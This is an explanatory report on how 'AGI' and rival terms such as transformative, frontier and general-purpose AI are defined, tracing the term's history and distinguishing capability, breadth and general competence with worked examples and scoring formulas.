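# Defining advanced AI: capability, generality and how each is measured

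## What do "AGI", "advanced AI" and the rival terms mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a name for AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they intend to build it, but they have no agreed definition. Two people can therefore agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. The term combines two ideas, how hard a task a system can do and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Rival terms such as "transformative AI", "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" keep one of these ideas, drop it, or replace it with something else.

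### Some basic vocabulary

A **task** is a piece of work, such as baking a loaf of bread, with a goal and a way to tell whether the goal was reached. A **benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. A driving test is a benchmark for people because every candidate has to park, turn and merge, and the examiner marks them all by the same criteria.

**Capability** means how difficult a task a system can do, in a stated domain and under stated conditions. Performance is what the system did on a particular test. A pupil's exam score can fall below her ability if she has a fever, or exceed it if she saw the questions beforehand. Inflated scores are a persistent worry with AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that exams written for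 people, such as the bar exam, do not separate a machine that repeats its training data from one that learns flexibly. A machine with a lawyer's score may therefore be unable to do what a person with that score could do.

**Generality** is how widely a system's ability extends. The word can mean the range of jobs a system can already do or its ability to cope with jobs nobody trained it for, and people often switch between the two meanings. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else. The first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

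### Where the term came from

In the 1950s and 1960s, the founders of AI largely aimed to imitate human-like general intelligence in hardware or software, according to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) by Ben Goertzel, the researcher who did most to spread the term AGI. They were optimistic, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

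The systems the field actually produced were narrow. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could only play chess. Goertzel says that when a narrow system's task changes even a little, somebody usually has to reprogram or reconfigure it. By the 1990s, grander ambitions could hurt a researcher's reputation. Goertzel told Musser that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase".

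The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud argued that fully automated arms production would make a stand-off between equal powers unstable, because neither side could risk starting to build late. He used the term for the kind of AI that could run such production. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that are usable in essentially any phase of industry or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They need not be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud cared that they could replace people, in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle. Most of the later dispute concerns three elements already in his definition: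 a level (the human brain), a range (essentially any phase of operations) and a consequence (people become replaceable). He does not address what to call a system that meets only one or two of them.

The term that spread came about separately. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI and could not settle on a title. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too edgy because narrow AI is real AI as well, as he explained in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The book, *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), used the name for work "explicitly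 focused on engineering general intelligence in the short term". A conference series running since 2006 spread the term among researchers. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after the book.

Why not simply "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using? Goertzel gives two reasons. The opposite of strong is weak, which seemed a needless insult to the people who built Deep Blue. And philosophers had already taken the phrase for a claim about minds, roughly that a suitably programmed computer really has one. "General intelligence", by contrast, echoed the "g factor" of psychology, the general factor that IQ tests are supposed to measure: a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in people's scores across many tests. (That echo is a mixed blessing. Psychologists still argue about what the g factor is, and Alison Gopnik of Berkeley told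 Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural".)

Goertzel had doubts about his own term from early on. He concedes that no real system will ever be totally general, because every system will be better at some problems than at others. In a paper for the 2010 AGI conference, he formally defined generality and distinguished it from degree of intelligence. Others disliked the label, including Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time. She calls it "a pejorative" because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on games, although some of the work on games later helped the whole field. Her objection is fair, but it concerns manners and funding more than whether the distinction is sound.

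Definitions of AGI later lost their connection with the physical world, Mitchell observes, while robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. More recently, according to Musser, many people have begun to conflate generality with superhuman intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, came to regret the term because it stresses generality above everything else. A reader's comment under *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was general, yet nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI "because we want human-level competence". The term refers to a range of abilities, but most people who use it also have a level of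 competence in mind.

### The main terms side by side

"AGI" is one of many competing terms for advanced AI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), by Matthijs Maas, collects 101 definitions of 69 such terms. About twenty of the definitions define AGI by the tasks a system can perform, and a few more define it by its economic impact. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, gives a shorter overview in *AGI*. The table draws on both works and on the forum post. Its last column shows whether each definition specifies a level of ability, a range of tasks or an effect on the world.

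| Term | Definition | Source | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (economic wording) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI's charter of 2018, via METR | Level (above humans) and range (most valuable work) |
| AGI (cognitive wording) | AI that would match or exceed people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks | Common usage, according to METR | Level and range |
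| Human-level AI | AI that can match people in every, or nearly every, sphere of intellectual activity | Maas's list | Level and range |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Maas's list | Level (including cost) and range (everything) |
| Transformative AI | AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Holden Karnofsky (2016), via *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* | Effect |
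| Advanced AI | Systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than existing ones, with no particular generality required | Allan Dafoe, via Maas | Level, relative to existing systems |
| Frontier AI | Highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced models | Maas's list | Level, relative to the current best, and range |
| General-purpose AI | AI that can do, or adapt to, a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for | Future of Life Institute, via *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* | Range |
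| Superintelligence | An intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | Nick Bostrom, via Maas | Level (far above humans) and range |

The two AGI rows define different things, though they look like paraphrases of each other. Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable work, so the charter's wording, read literally, includes physical labour that the cognitive wording leaves out. The charter also requires autonomy and better-than-human performance. METR reports the common definition but uses a stricter one itself, under which the AI must be able to take over nearly all non-physical work, do it as well as an expert, and complete complicated projects that last for months. The definitions in Maas's list vary even more. One requires only a "satisfactory level of performance" on a broad range of tasks, and offers a stronger version in which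 the system must do everything a person can. Another requires only that the system be able to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can.

"Human-level AI" is an odd term, Goertzel argues, because by the time a machine matched people in every respect, it would be vastly superhuman in many. Computers already multiply large numbers far better than anyone alive. He prefers "human-capable", meaning at least as good as people on each major aspect of human intelligence. "High-level machine intelligence" avoids this problem by requiring only that machines work better and more cheaply than people, but it requires this on every task, so a single occupation that machines couldn't master would be enough to delay it.

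Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world rather than by the properties of a system, so one very capable general system could meet the definition, and so could many narrow ones. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, defined it as software that makes the world economy's growth rate ten times faster, assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable. Without that assumption, a slow-moving legal system or a cautious banking sector could stop the same software from counting as transformative. Maas worries that observers may be able to apply definitions of this type only in hindsight, once the systems have spread through the economy. Some definitions of AGI are also based on economic effects, and METR mentions two, $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10%.

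Dafoe's "advanced AI" is the clearest example in the table of a capability-focused concept, meaning a definition that sets a level of ability or effect but leaves open how widely the ability extends. Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance writing in 2018, wanted to discuss systems much more capable and dangerous than those of his day without committing himself to the generality that "AGI" implies. A program that could design dangerous pathogens and do nothing else might qualify. The definition's weakness is the word "existing". Many ordinary chatbots now count as advanced compared with the systems of 2018, so anyone who borrows the definition needs to give a date for the comparison. They also need to say that the definition is Dafoe's, because another one in Maas's list does require generality, describing advanced AI as "highly capable and general purpose".

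General-purpose AI is defined mainly by generality. A system must be able to do many kinds of task, or unfamiliar ones, but the bar for how well it does them is low. The term covers GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would also cover a future AGI.

"Frontier AI" is the least stable of these terms. Maas finds three ways of defining it. The first is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, with 10^26 arithmetic operations as one proposed threshold. The second, which the table uses, compares a model with the best of its time. The third is based on specific dangerous abilities, such as designing chemical weapons. Under the second definition, a model stops being frontier AI when newer ones overtake it, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

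### Defining AI to build it, study it or regulate it

Without choosing a best term, Maas sorts them into four categories by what each describes: the form of the system (human-level AI, superintelligence and most definitions of AGI), the technical pathway that leads to it (such as copying a brain or building ever larger models), its impact on society (transformative AI), and the critical capabilities that make it risky (Dafoe's advanced AI). The categories overlap a little. "Frontier AI" appears under pathways when it is defined by computing power and under risk when it is defined by capability. OpenAI's charter definition appears under societal impact, although its wording is about what systems can do, and a system never used outside the laboratory would, strictly speaking, meet it.

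Maas's explanation of why the terms multiplied is probably more useful than his sorting of them. People define AI for at least three purposes. Researchers who want to build it need to agree on a goal and the steps towards it, so definitions by form or pathway suit them. People who study its effects on the world care less about how it works inside. Regulators need a definition that a court or an agency can apply, and Maas thinks that impacts and capabilities usually serve them better than form does. These communities also start with different ideas of what AI is. Maas cites work by Krafft and colleagues, who found that AI researchers favour definitions based on technical function, while definitions based on human-like performance are more common among policymakers.

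A definition that suits one purpose can fail badly at another, and a wrong choice hurts regulators most because they have to write the definition into rules and are then bound by it. Maas cites US export controls from the 1990s as a warning. They defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Speed was a reasonable proxy for military usefulness when officials chose it, but chips kept getting faster. Officials had to revise the number six times within a decade, and the controls still became steadily worse at keeping computing power from American adversaries. Defining "frontier AI" by a fixed amount of training computation carries the same risk.

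## How does general competence differ from being able to do many things?

Most definitions of AGI call for a wide range of ability, but few make clear whether a system must already have that range or only be able to acquire it. People tend to switch between these two meanings of "generality". A system has **breadth** if it can already do many kinds of task at a stated level. It has **general competence** if its ability carries over to tasks for which it wasn't specifically trained. For example, a job applicant who already does every part of the job has breadth, while one who has done none of it but learns fast has general competence.

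### Four cases

A program that beats every human at the board game Go has superhuman capability at Go, but it has no general competence because its breadth is one game, and it cannot play chess.

A weak assistant has almost the opposite profile. It sets timers, converts cups to grams, adds up a restaurant bill and drafts short thank-you notes, all about as well as a careful ten-year-old. Its breadth is wide if the required level is low. Raise the requirement to what a client would pay for, and the breadth shrinks to almost nothing, which is why any claim about breadth has to include a level. If programmers wrote each of these skills by hand, the assistant has no general competence either. (A weak assistant that coped, clumsily, with requests its makers never thought of would have some.)

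It is harder to judge whether a large bundle of specialist programs is generally competent. Imagine a thousand excellent programs behind one menu, including programs that prepare tax returns, read X-rays and play Go. The bundle is capable and broad, but if the government introduces a new kind of tax, somebody has to write a new program before the bundle can handle it.

Finally, an able novice can't prepare a tax return or read an X-ray, and she has never seen a Go board. With the books and some months of practice, she will do any of these things decently, including handling the new tax.

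| Case | Capability now | Breadth now | General competence | Given a job nobody foresaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Go program | Very high, in Go only | One game | None | Fails |
| Weak assistant | Low everywhere | Wide, at a low level | Little or none | Mostly fails |
| Bundle of specialist programs | High in every field it covers | Wide, at a high level | None | Fails until someone adds a program |
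| Able novice | Low in most fields | Narrow | High | Starts slowly, then does it |

The bundle and the novice are the hardest to rank. The bundle would score far higher on an exam held today, but the novice could score higher a year from now if the exam covered jobs that don't exist yet.

People seldom have to distinguish the ability to learn from the ability to do many things, because a person who has mastered many things has usually shown that she can learn. Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks this habit misleads us about machines. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) points out that we call a child intelligent because of what she can learn and an expert intelligent because of what he can do. AI developers routinely separate the two. A company can train a model, freeze it, and sell copies that never learn again. It can also pool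 the experience of thousands of copies, train a better version, and send the result to all of them as a download.

Drexler adds a hypothetical expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug or a brain defect. If she still produced brilliant solutions to problems, we would call her intelligent. Her case shows that general competence doesn't always require lasting learning. Working out an unfamiliar problem on the spot also counts, even if the solver has forgotten it by the next morning.

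Whether AlphaGo counts as general depends on whether "the system" means the finished program or the learning algorithm behind it. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go, could not play chess. But a variant of its learning algorithm broke previous records in chess, and the same algorithm also excelled at Atari video games, according to *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, a page on MIRI's website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The algorithm therefore has some general competence, within games, that the finished program lacks. Anyone who calls AlphaGo narrow or a step towards AGI should specify which one they mean.

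### One capacity that applies widely

Why can the novice learn all those jobs? Yudkowsky and others at MIRI think the answer is a single, widely applicable capacity to learn and to solve new problems. Their evidence is mostly a comparison between people and other animals. A peregrine falcon dives through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale dives miles below the surface of the sea, and neither would survive a day in the other's place. People have flown faster than the falcon and gone deeper than the whale, inside machines of their own design. Yet our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so evolution can hardly have supplied them with instincts for building submarines. The ability must come from learning about things we weren't born understanding. To judge how general a mind is, the MIRI page recommends asking how much it learns and not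 how much it knows. (François Chollet, an AI researcher, has built a formal definition of intelligence on a similar idea, the efficiency with which a system acquires skills.)

Some kinds of learning contribute more to general competence than others. The MIRI page describes two women who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises separate turn-by-turn routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be quicker on her three routes, and would then rank first in a test that covered only those. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid the rush hour, and perhaps design a street plan for another town.

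Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, draws the contrast differently in *Response to Blake Richards*, a reply to a neuroscientist who dislikes the term AGI. He suspects that many people picture advanced AI as a fancier version of today's tools, able to perform whatever tasks it has been trained for. He pictures a system that can acquire the knowledge and tools it lacks. If asked to predict how a protein folds without knowing how, it would download AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for the purpose. If AlphaFold didn't exist, it would start reading textbooks and try to invent it.

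Byrnes's main example is the mathematician John von Neumann as a young man. He asks whether von Neumann could build a first-rate system for folding proteins if he had the scientific literature, a computing cluster and thirty years. He also asks whether von Neumann could build a robot that directs traffic if he had a robotics lab and some technicians, or a factory for new materials if he had a lot of money. Byrnes answers "maybe" each time. He concedes that folding proteins, directing traffic and making chemicals have no skills in common, but says that figuring out what kind of system would do the job, and then building it, probably has a lot in common across all three. He suggests asking any successful startup founder for a list of everything they had to figure out.

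The example clearly separates whether a system can do a job from whether it can get the job done, two questions that people often confuse. It is less convincing as evidence that a single capacity is at work. It gives von Neumann, an extraordinary person, three decades and a staff, and even then he only might succeed. A bigger problem, which the MIRI page acknowledges, is that there is not yet a mature formal theory of generality, and MIRI cannot quantify "a wider range of environments" well enough to turn the phrase into a definition. People do learn a great variety of things that evolution never prepared them for. A single capacity would explain this, but so might a couple of dozen separate learning abilities that happen to occur together in humans.

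Nor did any individual build a moon rocket.

### Many services and no general agent

Drexler starts from the fact that the superhuman feats we see today come from organisations, in which people with different training do different parts of the work. A chemical company needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who can talk to customers. Their bodies of knowledge barely depend on each other, so they can learn in parallel, and there would be little benefit in one person learning all of it. Drexler expected advanced AI to develop the same way, into what he called "comprehensive AI services". This is a growing collection of systems, each performing some task for a client, that together come to cover practically every task without any one of them being a general agent.

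A menu with a thousand programs would not be enough, since it would fail on the new tax. Drexler's collection includes a service that develops new services, and he describes how the whole might work. Represent every task as a long list of numbers, so that similar tasks lie close together in an abstract space, and represent every service in the same space. When a request arrives, the system looks for the nearest services. A common measure of nearness is the cosine similarity between the request *q* and a service *k*:

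cos(*q*, *k*) = (*q* · *k*) / (|*q*| |*k*|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and usually close to 0 when they are unrelated. Online shops already match customers to products this way, and Alibaba does it with billions of items. Each service covers a region of the space of possible requests, and broader services cover larger regions. If no service covers a request, the development service gathers data and trains a new one to handle it. This takes extra time and computation for the first customer, but everyone can use the new service afterwards.

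With this addition, the bundle does acquire general competence. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, but he attributes that ability to the pool of services as a whole. He writes that if such a pool could do theoretical physics, discuss its tasks, design spacecraft and automate the design of its own successors, we would be inclined to call it general, high-level AI, even though nothing in it would have to resemble a mind.

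Richards asked whether a society of specialists, calling on artists for art and scientists for science, would deserve to be called AGI. Byrnes answers that an AI able to call on other AIs, and to build more of them when the existing ones fall short, is exactly what he means by the word. Byrnes and Drexler therefore largely agree about what the ability is, but they disagree about what it is made of. Drexler thinks that AI research divides into loosely connected jobs, such as designing training algorithms, benchmarks and chips, none of which requires universal competence. Byrnes thinks these jobs share a common core, understanding a problem and designing something to solve it, and that a mind can have more or less of it. If Drexler is right, a company could own a system with great general competence in which every component, tested alone, would show hardly any.

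Part of this picture has held up poorly since 2019, when Drexler wrote that generality in AI was "a challenge, not a default". *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, faults his report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. According to the post, the report gave the impression that somebody would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Instead, one language model now translates, summarises and writes code, covering a range of tasks that Drexler expected to require many narrower systems.

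I think his conceptual point has held up better than his forecast about components, because it never depended on how large the tiles would be. Some single models also contain specialised parts, so a system that looks like one general worker may be more like a firm of specialists. Drexler describes a 2017 translation system that contained thousands of small, initially identical networks and sent each fragment of a sentence to a handful of them. During training, the networks came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning, although nobody had assigned them these roles.

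### Is anything general?

Some researchers reject the whole discussion because they think nothing is general, including people. They often cite the **no-free-lunch theorem**, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two learning or optimisation methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

Suppose you see two binary digits and have to guess the third. There are eight possible sequences. One guesser always repeats the last digit, and is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111. Another always switches, and is right for 001, 010, 101 and 110. Each is right for four of the eight. If all eight sequences are equally likely, any other rule will also score four, because each guess is as likely to be wrong as right. A rule can only do better than chance if some sequences are more common than others and it predicts the common ones.

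So no learner can excel at everything, but that implies much less about AGI. The theorem's average gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, and most of those are patternless noise, whereas the world we live in is full of patterns. Chollet, in a passage that Yampolskiy (2020) quotes in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment. Richards invokes the theorem against AGI but concedes that the tasks we care about are a very different set from all possible tasks. He suspects that no single system will fold proteins, manage traffic and chat with you about your grandmother's visit. He may be right, but this is a hunch about engineering that the theorem doesn't support.

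*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem in terms of energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy *E* over *n* tasks has *E*/*n* for each, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will beat it. This is a different argument from the theorem, and it assumes that learning one task doesn't help with the next, though it often does. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) also favours specialised systems, but it acknowledges Stein's paradox, a result in statistics showing that a learner that pools three or more separate sets of data can achieve a lower average error than learners that handle each set alone. The paper responds that pooling may need more computation and makes it easier for malicious users to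 corrupt the data. Both concerns are reasonable, but *E*/*n* still looks too simple because it leaves out any benefit from learning tasks together.

An AI that contained many algorithms and chose among them would still be subject to the theorem, though Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks it could escape this way. A rule for choosing algorithms is an algorithm too, and over every possible problem it will choose badly as often as it chooses well.

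He also argues that humans are not general. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and machines have learned tasks that no unaided human could, such as reconstructing a face from a voice recording, recovering a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of the retina whether somebody smokes. To prove that humans cannot learn a task, he suggests estimating how fast an average person could learn it and showing that 120 years would not be enough.

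He also borrows an example from Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who has campaigned longest against the term AGI. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. Imagine cutting the nerve of an infant and inserting a device that permanently shuffles the fibres. Every bit of the original information still arrives, in a fixed but scrambled order, and LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Human vision relies on an inborn assumption that neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene. (Nobody has run this experiment, for obvious reasons.)

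Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but the definition is too demanding. It requires an agent to be able to learn everything any possible agent could learn, which no known creature or machine can do, and Yampolskiy himself infers that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. That leaves us without a word for the difference between the able novice and the Go program. He also depends heavily on the word "unaided". People did learn to identify smokers from retinal photographs, in the sense that matters to a clinic, by writing software that does it. He says that even humans with simple calculators are no match for such problems, but people also have computers and know how to program them.

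Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, are more careful about what "general" might mean. They separate the claim that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things from the claim that humanity can specialise in any given task, from medicine to plumbing to chess. This report treats the first as a claim about breadth and the second as a claim about general competence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both. They challenge the first by suggesting that we ask an average person to play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. They challenge the second with the example of Magnus Carlsen, who is widely considered the best chess player in history but is bad at chess compared with the best computers. It isn't even hard nowadays to write a program that beats him. He looks good only because other people are so bad at chess. Evolution equipped us to adapt within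 a range of tasks that mattered for survival, and we adapt poorly outside that range.

I think Carlsen's example better supports the other side. Chess played no part in human evolution, yet people learned it and developed an extensive theory of the game. His losses to computers show a ceiling on the level of human capability at chess, but the game is still within people's range because they can learn it.

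Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk objected that LeCun's argument confuses general with universal intelligence. They said the brain is general in the way that a Turing machine (an idealised computer that can carry out any computation) is general: given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains never have enough time, memory or attention, and that under real limits we can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". The arithmetic supports this. With just ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 2^1024 (roughly 10^308) different rules for turning them into a yes or a no, and nobody will learn more than a vanishing fraction of those. But the same is true of every physical system. Measured by the fraction of possible problems they can handle, a person, a mouse and a thermostat all score practically zero, so this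 measure cannot be used to determine which is more general.

Generality can sensibly be treated as a matter of degree, relative to a stated range of tasks. MIRI and Byrnes both say they don't mean universality. MIRI ranks Deep Blue, the algorithms behind AlphaGo, and human beings in ascending order of generality, and acknowledges that people can't match the best chess programs. For Byrnes, the "general" in AGI means "not specific", as in the remark that Boston generally has nice weather, which a blizzard doesn't refute. Goldfeder and colleagues consider this limited sense a contradiction in terms, but it is common in English. A general hospital, for example, offers many kinds of medical care but not services outside medicine.

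A claim of generality on this view needs several things filled in: the range of tasks, the level required, and how much time, help and equipment the system may use. Goldfeder and colleagues supply a useful grid for the range. A definition can require an AI to *do* tasks or to be able to *learn* them, and the tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Their own proposal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important we do and can also fill gaps where we are incapable. Despite their hostility to the word "general", this is a demand for general competence with the range written in. (Somebody still has to decide what counts as important, and to whom.)

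Their criticism also leaves a difficulty unresolved, because people write the tests and choose ones they can understand. If humans have blind spots, a test on which they get full marks may be a poor measure of ability at tasks beyond human reach. It can also be unclear which of two systems ranks higher. The order is clear when one can learn everything the other can and more. But Yampolskiy notes that the abilities of different species overlap without one set containing the other, and Goldfeder and colleagues mention that some animals navigate by echo. To rank a bat against a dog, you would have to decide how much echolocation is worth compared with a good sense of smell. The obvious way to avoid that judgment is to count tasks.

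### Why counting uses fails

Counting a system's uses is a poor way to measure its generality, because the count depends on how the uses are described. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "predicting the next piece of text", which is the operation the model actually performs. If the use is "social media", the model has many uses, since it could equally serve in banking, medicine and so on. But much simpler software has more. Nearly every industry uses JSON serialisers, which convert data into a standard text format so that programs can exchange it, and symmetric encryption, which scrambles and unscrambles messages with one shared key. By this count, both are more "general-purpose" than the language model. If the use is "predicting the next piece of text",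 the model has exactly one use, which makes it as narrow as a program can be.

An encryption routine does the same thing for a bank as for a hospital, so I think counting the industries or products that use it measures the variety of its customers rather than its breadth. To measure breadth, we need tasks that make different demands on the system, so that success at one doesn't guarantee success at another.

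According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, a leaked document revealed that OpenAI and Microsoft privately treated a system as "general" if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. This in effect counts a system's uses and weights each by its price. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that, by this measure, Aladdin, the software with which the investment firm BlackRock managed $21.6 trillion of assets in 2020, would be much more general than language models, and Google's advertising algorithms probably would be too. The Aladdin example is weak because assets under management are not revenue, but the advertising example supports their objection. Google earned about $238 billion from advertising in 2023, and selling advertisements is still one line of business.

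El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards counting the functions that a system offers to outside users, though they admit that this is not fully rigorous, since some functions are broader than others. This method can give odd results. A language model that outsiders can use only through a single function, "continue this text", counts as specialised on their definition, however large it is. Its owner could make it more general by adding separate buttons for "translate", "summarise" and "write a poem", without changing the model.

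All three methods depend on how finely one divides tasks. Running a restaurant can count as one task or ten thousand. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add a finding from the sociology of work that employees at every level, including managers, do more than their instructions specify and could not put much of what they do into words. A program that could do everything in a waiter's job description might still be a bad waiter. General competence would show in the work that nobody wrote down, which a count of listed tasks necessarily leaves out.

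### Generality as an average score

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose to stop asking whether AI systems are intelligent and to ask how general they are. Scientists have never agreed on what intelligence is, they argue, and tests of it are a poor guide to usefulness. They compared rankings of language models on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test, with rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. A model with a higher score on the puzzles was not necessarily more popular. (This is suggestive at best, since a popular answer need not be a clever one.)

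Their definition sidesteps the slicing problem by making somebody choose the tasks and their weights in advance. Let *Q* be a probability distribution over tasks, which fixes how much each task counts, and let *f*_M(*t*) be the score of model M on task *t*, between 0 and 1. The generality of M is its expected score:

E_G(M) = E_{t∼Q}[*f*_M(*t*)]

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are a hundred equally weighted tasks, one of which is Go. The Go program scores 1 on Go and 0 on everything else, so its average is 0.01. The weak assistant scores 0.30 on every task, the bundle 0.90 and the novice 0.10, so those are their averages. This is a reasonable ranking of what each can do today. But if the evaluator cares mostly about Go and gives it 90% of the weight, the Go program's average rises to 0.90, level with the bundle. The measure is therefore only as good as the choice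 of *Q*, which the formula does not determine.

Dhar and colleagues contrast generality with two assumptions they want to discard. **Stability** is the belief that the same set of tasks will always be the right one to test. **Realism** is the belief that a hidden property called intelligence produces the scores. They imagine three engineers, each designing a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who believes in stability trains her robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The engineer who believes in realism searches for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity can satisfy the conflicting demands of the three games. The engineer who pursues generality optimises for average performance across all three games, and his robot does well at each.

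But his robot practised polo, which was in *Q* from the start, so its success there is no evidence of how it would do at a fourth sport. Comparing it with a robot that never practised polo is hardly fair. The story illustrates breadth. Dhar and colleagues nearly say this in a footnote, where they explain that by generality they mean observed performance across tasks, not "generalization" in the sense of learning theory.

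They do try to generalize to new tasks. If an evaluator picks tasks at random from *Q*, good results on the sample are evidence about the tasks in *Q* that she didn't pick. They calculate that with *n* tasks and *m* examples of each, the margin of error shrinks roughly as 1/√(*nm*). That is too optimistic, because an earlier step in their proof includes an error term that shrinks only as 1/√*n*, however large *m* becomes, and they drop this term from the final result without justification. The earlier step is also more plausible, since a million questions about four sports won't reveal much about a fifth. The calculation also assumes that future tasks come from the same distribution as past ones, which wasn't true of the new tax.

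As Dhar and colleagues define it, general competence does reduce to breadth, combined with level in a single number, E_G. (They also borrow the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, which concerns how consistently a system solves everything up to its level of difficulty.) The bundle scores 0.90 and the novice 0.10, but you can't tell from these scores which of them will cope with the new tax.

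For the formula to capture the difference, *Q* would have to include tasks that nobody had prepared the system for, and the score would have to allow for learning. The score of M on task *t* would become *f*_M(*t*, *b*), where *b* is a learning budget measured in hours, examples or money. On a job invented after the programmers finished the bundle, with a budget of six months, the novice might now score 0.8, while the bundle would still score 0 unless it came with something like Drexler's development service.

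A committed realist would say that these scores reveal the single capacity Yudkowsky and Byrnes have in mind. Dhar and colleagues reply that scores on different tasks can rise and fall together simply because the tasks make overlapping demands. If that explains the pattern, there is no need to posit a hidden intelligence. They may be right, but an evaluator of general competence doesn't have to settle the question, because she can give the system a task it has never seen and measure how long it takes to learn it.

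## Why use separate concepts for capability and generality?

Anyone who wants people to discuss capability and generality separately has to show that using the single word "AGI" for both leads to mistakes. Showing that the two differ isn't enough, because one word can usefully cover different things. "Healthy" is a useful word, for example, even though a person's heart can fail while their knees are fine.

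### One word for several events

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that different definitions of AGI set different thresholds, and that AI systems have such uneven abilities that they may cross those thresholds years apart. If so, the question "when will AGI arrive?" has several correct answers, and people who don't say which definition they mean will misunderstand each other.

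Definitions of AGI differ, and an AI system can meet some of them without meeting others. The second point used to seem doubtful. If AI had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, one system would have met most definitions at roughly the same time. Instead, AI has strengths and weaknesses that would rarely occur together in one person. Toner notes that serious people announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

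Similarly, there was no year in which machines overtook people at mechanical tasks in general. In an exchange that Milan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Andrew Conner imagines someone in the nineteenth century looking forward to an "artificial general machine". Since then, machines have become far better than people at digging holes and bending metal. But a dishwasher saves time without doing a much better job than a person, and people still do most of the work of making clothes.

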